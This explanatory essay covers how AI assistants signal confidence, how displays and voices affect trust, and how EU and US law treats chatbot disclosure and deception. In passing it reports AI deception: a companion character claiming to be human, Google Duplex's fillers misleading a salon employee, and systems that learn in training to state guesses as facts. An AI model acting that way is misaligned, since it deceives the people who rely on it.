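Below some level of confidence, an assistant would do better to say that it doesn't know. Where that level lies depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and no answer is worth 0, then answering pays only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

where *p* is the chance of being right. When a mistake costs three times what a right answer gains, the threshold is 75 per cent. When it costs nine times as much, as it might for someone about to miss a flight, the threshold is 90 per cent.

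Correcting the labels can change which answers the assistant gives. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the assistant in the example would give all 100 answers labelled 95 per cent sure, gaining 80 points for the right ones and losing 180 for the wrong ones. With the corrected label of 80 per cent, it would withhold them.

Withholding answers also deprives users of correct ones. With a threshold of 75 per cent and corrected labels, the assistant would drop the whole 70 per cent group, which contains 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A small change in the estimate can also determine whether an answer is shown. When Meyer and colleagues asked the models about the same answers again in equivalent words, for instance by asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right, between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed a threshold of 80 per cent.

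Long answers are harder to judge because one sentence may be wrong while the rest are right. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 short biographical claims and state its confidence in each as a percentage. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted 5. The model's average confidence was 92 per cent for the supported claims and 83 per cent for the contradicted ones, and one of the contradicted claims scored at least 90. Five errors are too few for precise estimates, but they show that readers can't identify every false claim from the percentage beside it.

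### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have included this aim in their published guidance on how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

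OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, whereas most benchmarks score the two equally. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, and the threshold can't be calculated without that figure. The harm also varies, since a wrong dose does more damage than a wrong film recommendation. Anthropic's wording covers underconfidence as well as overconfidence, but Anthropic also states an aim without committing to a maximum level of error. Outsiders could judge how well either company meets its aim if it published how often each new model's plain, hedged and strongly worded answers were right.

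### Words, numbers, highlights and links

A chatbot's screen can show doubt in ways other than the wording of an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, compared some of these ways in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. The screenshot showed a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage (85 or 30), icons for sources, icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or nothing extra.

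The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the assigned confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Participants trusted labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, but the type of display made no difference once they learned whether the answer was right.

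The discussion so far concerns a single screenshot, but someone who uses an assistant every day might learn that "low confidence" answers often fail and then find the label more useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence.

A single score for a long answer can't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single score for the answer, and another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw red shading on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw no display of uncertainty.

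The detailed displays didn't make people more careful. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the model on 73 per cent of questions, while those who saw no scores agreed on 67 per cent. The diagram led people to check less. They opened the provided links on 32 per cent of questions instead of 56, and searched the web on 25 per cent instead of 34. No display improved accuracy, which was 66 per cent without scores and between 62 and 65 per cent with them.

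The scores may be the cause. The researchers kept all the model's scores, including overconfident ones, to reproduce current practice. Even so, the diagram seems to have made the answer look as if someone had already examined it. Warren and colleagues describe another study in which highlighting doubtful passages did reduce overreliance, but also led people to reject more correct answers.

Links to sources let users check whether an answer is right, while a confidence figure only shows how likely it is to be right. Given a figure of 80 per cent, the traveller with the passport card would know to look up the rule, and a link to the government's page would let them do so. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained. In the same experiment, sources also made people more confident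 in their answers, and other research suggests that many people never open the links.

A source can also be missing or fail to support the claim. In records from the AI search engine Perplexity, Biswas and Lin found that about 40 per cent of the replies with citation-like wording had no source attached, though the export may have lost some sources. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred a quoted excerpt beside each claim, which takes less effort to check and makes an invented source easier to spot. A link helps less with the physics problem, where users need to check the calculation.

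### Could a synthetic voice carry the same estimate?

In principle, a spoken assistant could sound brisk when its estimated chance of being right is 95 per cent and hesitant when it is 60 per cent. The language model would have to pass its corrected estimate to the speech generator. Developers would also need a table of pauses, speeds and pitch patterns showing how confident each sounds to listeners, similar to the phrase dictionary for wording.

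Developers should fit that table to listeners' judgments of how certain a voice sounds, rather than to recordings of people who felt unsure. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011), Pon-Barry and Shieber asked speakers how certain they were and asked listeners how certain the same speakers sounded. The answers often differed, so a voice that copied unsure speakers might not sound unsure.

An experiment cited in the survey *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) found that listeners hear hesitation in a synthetic voice as doubt, including when the voice is answering questions. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues had people rank weather forecasts read by a synthetic voice from precise to vague. Forecasts with a questioning rise in pitch sounded vaguest, and those with a pause came second. Raising or lowering the average pitch had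 less effect, and about half of the 20 people in the first pilot ranked a voice the same whether its pitch had changed by 10 per cent or not at all.

Stokes and colleagues then asked 109 participants to use forecasts to decide whether to salt the roads. Some heard a plain forecast in an ordinary voice. Others heard a hedged forecast in which the voice paused before numbers, and slowed down and dropped in pitch on numbers and hedges. The study also compared precise and vague versions of written forecasts and charts. The vaguer versions had no measurable effect on people's decisions, their confidence in those decisions or their trust in the forecast.

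This is weak evidence against the idea. Each version had only about 18 participants, and both forecasts gave the same temperatures and probabilities, so someone who followed the numbers had no reason to decide differently. The hedges and the hesitant delivery always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The system also expressed doubt about the weather rather than about its own reliability.

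The missing experiment would give two groups of listeners the same spoken answers. One group would hear a voice that hesitates more when an answer is less likely to be right, and the other would hear an even voice. If the method works, the first group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Researchers would also have to find out how many levels of confidence listeners can tell apart by voice. If they can tell only two or three apart, saying "I'm not sure about this one" would convey nearly as much information and be much harder to miss.

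### Objections to showing doubt

A well-calibrated assistant would hedge only where it is often wrong. Many people find hedged answers tiresome, and a hedge on every answer is useless. Suppose an assistant can sort 1,000 answers into a group of 900, of which 99 per cent are right, and a group of 100, of which 60 per cent are right. Hedging only the smaller group would put a warning on 40 of the 49 wrong answers and leave 900 answers plain. An assistant that can't sort its answers that well would have to hedge many good answers to cover the bad ones, and people would still have reason to find it tiresome.

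Companies may also worry that users prefer certainty, and the evidence is mixed. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, and 42 per cent said the same even about games and role-play. Yet the human raters who help to train assistants mark hedged answers down, and participants in the experiment thought better of answers labelled as confident.

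Some of that advantage disappears when people discover a mistake. Their trust and overall impressions then fell further if the label had shown high confidence. One interviewee said that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, though, the researchers told everyone whether the answer was right. Ordinary users may never find out, so a company could benefit from sounding certain without losing trust when its AI is wrong.

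A precise figure such as "87 per cent" looks like a measurement, and Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust it too much even when it is accurate on average. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people trusted percentages slightly less than labels, so there is little sign that numbers inflate trust in general. In the interviews, though, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

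The numbers are also less exact than they look. Rewording the request for a percentage moved the two models' scores by 4 to 8 points on average, so the difference between 84 and 87 per cent means very little. A rounded statement such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this one are right" would avoid false precision and make clear what the number refers to. A company would still have to test this wording on users, who may disagree about what counts as an answer "like this one".

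## Should assistants be made to sound less human?

Designers could make it more obvious that an assistant is a machine by labelling it on screen, giving it an audibly artificial voice or using an interface without conversation. These measures are most useful when people might not realise they are dealing with AI, as on the phone. Most people who open a chatbot already know what it is, but that doesn't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. Making an assistant less human-like could even make wrong answers harder to spot if it removes expressions of doubt, which people also find human-like.

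### Reminders

The mildest proposal is to keep the assistant's manner and add a notice that the user is talking to AI, which some laws now require. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 adults in the UK. Participants rated their support for a government policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

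Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. A further test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. People had noticed the label, since 98 per cent of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But it gave them no new information, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5 per cent falsely remembered one.

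The experiment measured political opinions rather than reliance on factual answers, and it used policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. But the explanation probably applies more widely. People became more resistant when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do, which they hadn't known before. For factual questions, the equivalent might be telling users how often the assistant gets such questions wrong.

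Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may also do harm (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because software won't judge or tease them, and confiding strengthens the attachment. A reminder could therefore deepen the bond, or make a lonely person feel lonelier. They warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

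The two researchers base this argument on research on attachment, not a test of reminders, and they accept that reminders may be useful in less emotional conversations. Their objection also doesn't apply to a user who sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human, because that user wants to know. The companion character that called itself "fully flesh and blood" gave a false answer to that question.

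### Emotion only on request

Joshi and colleagues at CDT go further, saying in the summary of their recommendations that role-play and simulated emotion should be opt-in. They are less strict in the detailed recommendations, where they ask companies to say clearly that such behaviour is fictional, remind users of this and make it easy to opt out. They also suggest a setting that removes the social and emotional layers, "possibly" as the default.

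Many people never change a default, so it matters whether simulated emotion is opt-in or opt-out. If it were opt-in, only users who had requested a warm manner would see "I'm so glad you asked" in the passport answer, whereas most users would presumably still see it if it were opt-out.

Joshi and colleagues want companies to make their assistants avoid some behaviour by default, such as expressing distress or using guilt when someone tries to leave, whatever the user's other settings. They also call for a way to report such replies in the app, and for independent sycophancy benchmarks with published results. A company would still have to decide what counts as simulated emotion. For example, "Happy to help" describes a feeling, but many people would call it ordinary politeness.

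### Editing the text

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite chatbot replies from 700 exchanges to seem less human. At least one of each reply's two readers found something human-like in about 80 per cent of the replies. The researchers sorted the edits into 28 types, 13 of which they hadn't found in earlier research.

| What people changed | Before | After |
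|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" |
| Membership of humanity | "we are saved" | "humans are saved" |
| Casual enthusiasm | "I'm ready!" | "Prepared for input." |
| Doubt | "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua." | A plain statement that both are popular pets |

The last row shows that making an assistant sound less human can conflict with calibration. Participants thought expressions of uncertainty made a system seem able to reflect on whether it was right, and even "Confidence: 100%" had this effect. They often deleted hedges from statements that seemed factual, though they added them to matters of opinion. Editing an assistant this way could remove the hedges that warn people about errors. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty" might be a compromise, but they had a weaker effect than first-person ones in the medical experiment by Kim and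 colleagues.

Other edits failed to make the text sound less human. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that it had a childhood. The study collected possible edits but did not test whether they change what people believe or do. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed such edits, only five had tested whether the edits made text seem less human.

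Removing human-like language doesn't seem to put users off. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by using an older language model, GPT-2, to compare two probabilities:

human-like tone = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

One measure of how human a text sounds gives "Hello!" a score above zero, because it comes more often from people than from things, and gives computer code a score below zero. Researchers applied the measure to large collections of replies that people had compared and found that the preferred replies sounded slightly less human. The largest gap in any collection was 4 per cent. For greetings, however, people preferred somewhat more human-like replies.

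They then trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. The retrained model sounded less human and did at least as well overall on a standard benchmark. The benchmark itself may explain part of that result, because in one set of mathematics questions "I" appeared in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, which favours any model that avoids the word. When people compared replies from the two models, they preferred the retrained one for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

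These results seem to contradict the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which 76 per cent wanted a more human-like chatbot. People may like the idea of a human-like chatbot but choose the more direct answer when they see two side by side. Some participants who preferred the retrained model called it less wordy, and one objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry".

Changing an assistant's wording probably does more to make it seem less human than replacing its portrait with a robot icon. Reani and colleagues compared eight versions of their financial adviser with different combinations of name, picture and writing style, and writing style influenced how human it seemed the most. But all three features together explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, so even a complete redesign might not change most users' impressions much.

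### Google Duplex and the "um"

People usually know when they are typing to an assistant because they opened the app, but a phone call can come from anyone. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience a recording of the company's phone-booking system, Duplex, calling a hair salon. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" at natural moments, and the employee who answered gave no sign of realising that the caller was a machine. The audience applauded, but critics accused Google of deception. Within days, the company promised that Duplex would identify itself.

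Google's engineers explained that the hesitations made the speech sound more natural and filled time while the system was still processing. The "um" accurately signalled a delay, but it also helped mislead the employee about who was calling. Unlike the label in the chatbot experiment, a disclosure would have told the employee something new.

### A ring modulator for every talking machine

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, an essay first published by IEEE Spectrum in January 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose that listeners should be able to tell from the voice alone that a machine is speaking. They ask companies to put all synthetic speech through a ring modulator, an effect that mid-twentieth-century sound engineers used to make actors sound like robots. The best-known examples are the voices of the Daleks in the television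 series Doctor Who.

A ring modulator multiplies the voice signal by a steady tone. Multiplying a tone of frequency *a* by a tone of frequency *b* produces two new tones, at the difference and the sum of the frequencies:

sin(2π*at*) × sin(2π*bt*) = ½ cos(2π(*a* − *b*)*t*) − ½ cos(2π(*a* + *b*)*t*)

For example, a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz (vibrations per second) also contains tones at 400, 600 and higher multiples of 200. A 30-hertz modulator turns the 200-hertz tone into tones at 170 and 230 hertz, the 400-hertz tone into tones at 370 and 430, and so on. The new tones aren't multiples of 200, so they don't blend into a single clear pitch, and the voice sounds rough and metallic.

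Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 per cent. They don't give a formula for the strength, but one way to apply it is to mix the effect with the original voice:

output = 0.8 × voice + 0.2 × voice × sin(2π × 30*t*)

The signal then wavers between 60 and 100 per cent of its original strength 30 times a second. Most of the original voice remains, so the words should still be clear.

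They prefer an audio effect to a label because synthetic speech turns up in so many forms. A spoken disclosure at the start of a call doesn't help someone who hears a clip from the middle or doesn't speak the language. The effect would work in any language, even on a recording only a second long, and needs little enough computation to apply during a live conversation. To demonstrate it, they ran an AI-generated podcast through a 50-line program written by Anthropic's Claude.

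Some commenters on Schneier's blog found the samples grating, and one who used headphones could bear only part of each clip. Schneier and Raghavan expect the industry to test different settings, so a gentler version might be possible, though it would be easier to miss. Other commenters said the samples sounded like a bad phone connection rather than a robot. That counts against the claim that everyone will recognise the effect, although listeners could learn what it means if every company used it.

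Accessibility is a more serious problem. Schneier and Raghavan say the effect doesn't make speech harder to understand, but a commenter with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to follow. That sample used 40 per cent, twice the proposed minimum, so the complaint doesn't show that the minimum would be unusable. Blind people who listen to synthetic speech for hours a day would also hear far more of the effect than most people. One solution would be to keep the effect for calls to other people but let users switch it off on their own devices, where they already know the voice is synthetic.

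The most common objection was that criminals would leave the effect out. Schneier and Raghavan accept this, but reply that no security standard stops everyone and that most synthetic speech will come from the voice services of major companies. But a standard that honest companies follow could make the remaining fake voices more convincing. Suppose that, of 100 unfamiliar callers who sound human, 50 are people, 45 are AI systems run by honest companies and 5 are fraudsters' AI systems. If the 45 honest systems adopt the effect, the chance that a caller without it is a person rises from 50 per cent to 91 per cent (50 in 55). The public would need to learn that the effect identifies a voice as synthetic, but that a voice without it is not necessarily human.

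### A machine can still be wrong

People who recognise a synthetic voice would still have to judge what it told them. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, call trust calibrated when people's willingness to accept answers without checking matches how accurate and checkable those answers are. A ring modulator would make an assistant's voice sound robotic whether its answers were right or wrong, so it can't help people tell them apart. At best, it would make people more cautious about every answer, and if the assistant were usually right, they would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

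It is unclear whether a robotic voice would make people more cautious. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice design in AI self-diagnosis, cites a survey of earlier research in which people generally found human-like voices more likeable and often more trustworthy than synthetic ones. The survey found inconsistent evidence that human-like voices changed behaviour, for example by being more persuasive. The study also describes a proposal for "xenomorphic" medical AI, which would be given non-human features to distinguish it from a doctor. This could prevent patients from mistaking the software for a doctor, but they might still believe a wrong diagnosis.

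A machine-like manner could even increase trust, because many people expect machines not to make mistakes. Participants in the rewriting study by Cheng and colleagues saw factual and grammatical errors as signs of a human, and corrected them to make the text less human-like. In an experiment with 2,400 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed, so removing human-like cues might not change how competent people think an assistant is.

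### Doing without the conversation

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that the conversational format is itself the problem. A search engine shows several sources for people to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer that looks complete and leaves out other views. The format also discourages people from challenging that answer, because chatbots often offer a choice of what to do next but rarely suggest that the answer is open to dispute. Social habit also leads people to treat the software as a competent partner. Over time, Ghosh and colleagues argue, people who get used to finished answers may lose the skill and motivation to weigh evidence for themselves.

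If this argument is right, a robotic voice would leave most of the problem in place. Ghosh and colleagues want more AI tools built for particular tasks, with controls such as sliders, simulations and structured searches that show how the result changes with the input. Typed questions would remain as an extra option. One of their examples is Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around the user's uploaded documents and cites them in the text. NotebookLM also generated Schneier and Raghavan's podcast, which has two human-sounding hosts, so one product can move away from chat in one feature and imitate people in another. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that companies that keep the chatbot offer several answers to questions that have more than one.

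A traveller with a passport card could use a form instead of an assistant. It would ask for the destination, the document and whether the traveller was flying or driving, then show "valid" or "not valid" with a link to the rule, without any expression of sympathy or words like "definitely". But "valid" is still an unqualified statement, so the traveller would have no more reason to doubt it if it were wrong than to doubt a wrong answer from the assistant. The form's advantages are that its makers could check every possible answer in advance and that the traveller could easily check the rule.

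Some evidence suggests that the format matters. Jaidka and Cai describe an experiment in the United States and India in which people who explored political information through a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than people who saw a list of results. Those whose chatbot used a search system based on GPT-4o also became worse at recognising misinformation, but that system found less relevant material, so the conversational format may not have been the cause. Another study they cite, which tracked 900 American adults, weakens the case for citations as a remedy. People who saw an AI-generated summary clicked on one of its sources in only 1 per cent of visits.

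### People who benefit from a human manner

Ghosh and colleagues object to chat as the standard format for everything, but they accept that it helps some people, including language learners, people with certain disabilities and people who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces. For some of these users, the tool works partly because its manner is natural. Someone learning to speak French, for example, needs a natural voice to imitate, and a ring modulator would distort it. Many participants in the rewriting study also found human-like replies easier and more intuitive, though others called them creepy or worried about manipulation.

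The benefits for lonely people are less certain. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, but also research that linked heavy use to greater loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But ten minutes a day is modest use, and people assigned a chatbot may respond differently from those who seek one out.

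Removing a warm manner can also hurt people who have grown used to it. Joshi and colleagues report that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described the loss as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Supporters of a human manner can take such distress as proof that the relationship mattered to the user. Critics can reply that the company encouraged the attachment and could end it at any time. Either way, a setting that users control would cause less distress than a sudden change for everyone, and new users could start with the plainer version before they form a bond.

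## What does the law forbid or require?

The clearest rules forbid an assistant from posing as a human or a licensed professional. A company can also be liable when its chatbot gives wrong information, and both EU and US law ban some kinds of deception. But none of these rules requires an assistant's confidence to match its accuracy. A confident tone usually matters in law only when combined with something else, such as a false credential or a serious injury.

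### Posing as a human

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page includes an exception for cases where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

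The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, limit the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that the system is AI. A service open to the general public can't rely on the exception if its users may include children, elderly people or others who find AI harder to recognise. Popular chatbots therefore need a notice, even though nearly all their users already know they are AI.

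Tone of voice affects whether the exception applies. The guidelines contrast a robot voice, which makes the system easier to recognise, with a "genuine human-sounding voice". But under the guidelines, distinctive sounds are not enough on their own, so a company that used Schneier and Raghavan's ring modulator would probably still have to tell callers in words that they are talking to AI. An AI agent that phones a business to make a booking, as Google Duplex did, must say that it is AI and whom it is calling for.

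One prominent notice that the user is talking to an AI is usually enough. The European Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people face a higher risk of being misled, as with health, legal or financial advice, or of becoming attached, as with companion apps. An assistant must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks. On that reading, the companion character that called itself "fully flesh and blood" in November 2026 broke the rule if its maker offers the app in the EU.

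The guidelines say that the notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust in the content. But the notice contains no information about accuracy, so it may not achieve this.

A narrower California law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company sells it, a general assistant with a good memory and a warm manner might qualify. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and most stand-alone voice devices.

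The operator has to tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. An operator could argue that nobody who downloads a companion app would reasonably think so, whatever its characters claim. For users it knows are minors, the operator must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat the disclosure at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

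California added to these protections in September 2026. The new law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give all users the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

China's internet regulator took a broader approach in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI, including when users showed signs of dependence, and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also forbade providers to manipulate users emotionally.

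### Posing as a professional

California bans people from using titles or letters that imply a health-care licence they don't have, and a bill, AB 489, extended these bans to AI. Before the bill, the bans explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), applies the existing bans to companies whose AI uses a protected term in its advertising or replies. It also forbids any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce both rules, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

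The fake counsellor with a licence number that Shi and colleagues showed to participants would very likely break this law. A chatbot that calls itself an "AI doctor" is a less obvious case because it doesn't claim that a human is giving the advice, but it could still break one of the older bans if the title implies a licence.

AB 489 applies to terms, letters and phrases. It therefore covers false credentials that make a chatbot seem authoritative, but not an authoritative tone, such as a calm, clinical voice.

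Federal law can also apply to claims of expertise in other professions. DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers of its own. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The final order, issued in early 2025, bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

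The FTC's case was based on what the company had promised its customers. If a company makes no such promise and its chatbot merely sounds like a lawyer, the agency has a much weaker case.

### Giving wrong information

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that explained this policy.

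Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another, so the airline was liable despite the link. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

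The tribunal didn't consider how sure the chatbot sounded. But tone could matter in a similar case, because it is less reasonable to rely on an answer that begins with "I'm not certain". This gives companies a legal incentive to add a warning to every answer.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its facts were unusually favourable to the customer because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the company's own policy to someone about to buy a ticket. If the airline's chatbot had told the traveller from Chicago that a passport card was enough to fly to Toronto, similar reasoning would probably apply. A general assistant is a harder case, because its maker has no part in the flight and usually warns users that answers may be wrong.

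### Manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
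3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition can be met even if no human intended to deceive. The guidelines define a deceptive technique as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The ban can apply, for instance, when a system learns to deceive during reinforcement learning because this improves its performance. That could describe an assistant whose training rewarded it for stating guesses as facts.

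But the guidelines also say that a system that "incidentally" gives false information may not count as deceptive. This is more likely to apply if the company has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and if the system isn't intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The guidelines don't discuss whether stating an invented fact with certainty makes it deceptive.

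For the third condition, a regulator needs enough evidence that the technique can change people's behaviour, but doesn't have to prove that it has done so. The European Commission lets the regulator draw on existing scientific knowledge, so the experiments on strengtheners and reliance could be relevant. However, a minor influence isn't enough, and many of the effects researchers have measured for voice and warmth are small.

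The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Latvia's central bank notes that amendments added prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, and that the guidelines don't cover these additions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. These are the highest fines in the Act, which the European Commission gives as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

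Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It seems to fit confident wording better because it doesn't require significant harm. However, it probably doesn't cover private conversations with an assistant, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and also disseminates it to the public.

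A service like Character.AI, where users publish characters for other people to talk to, is closer to the definition. If regulators classified an assistant with web search as a search engine, other parts of the Act would apply to it, but Article 25 would not. The article also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act "narrow by design".

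The FTC's definition of deception is broader. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. It also considers the overall impression, including implied claims.

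The FTC could argue that giving every answer in the same confident voice implies that every answer is reliable. The company would reply that the voice was merely fluent and that its terms warned of mistakes. The FTC would then need evidence that listeners took the voice as a promise of accuracy.

### A wrong dose in an assured voice

Suppose someone asks a general voice assistant for the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The correct dose is 100 milligrams, but the assistant says 500 in a brisk, even voice. It has identified itself as AI and has not claimed to hold a medical licence. Its maker has never advertised medical expertise, and the terms of service warn that the assistant can make errors. The user takes 500 milligrams, faints and breaks a hip.

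| Rule | Does it reach the answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | It requires a notice that this is AI, and perhaps reminders |
| SB 243 | No | The notice was given, and the law doesn't regulate medical accuracy |
| AB 489 | No | No term or phrase implied a licence |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | The harm is significant, but the voice must count as a deceptive technique that changed the user's decision |
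| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not | The conversation was private |
| FTC deception standard | Possibly | The voice would have to imply a misleading claim about reliability |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Possibly | The maker must owe a duty of care, and the user's reliance must be reasonable |

A single wrong dose would make a weak case under Article 5, since the company could call it an ordinary hallucination. The case would be stronger if the company had released the assistant knowing from its own tests that 30 per cent of the doses it stated with confidence were wrong. The European Commission asks whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. The company would also be less able to rely on the exemption for hallucinations because the question was about health, although the guidelines don't explain how the exemption applies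 to a general assistant that people use for medical questions without its maker's encouragement.

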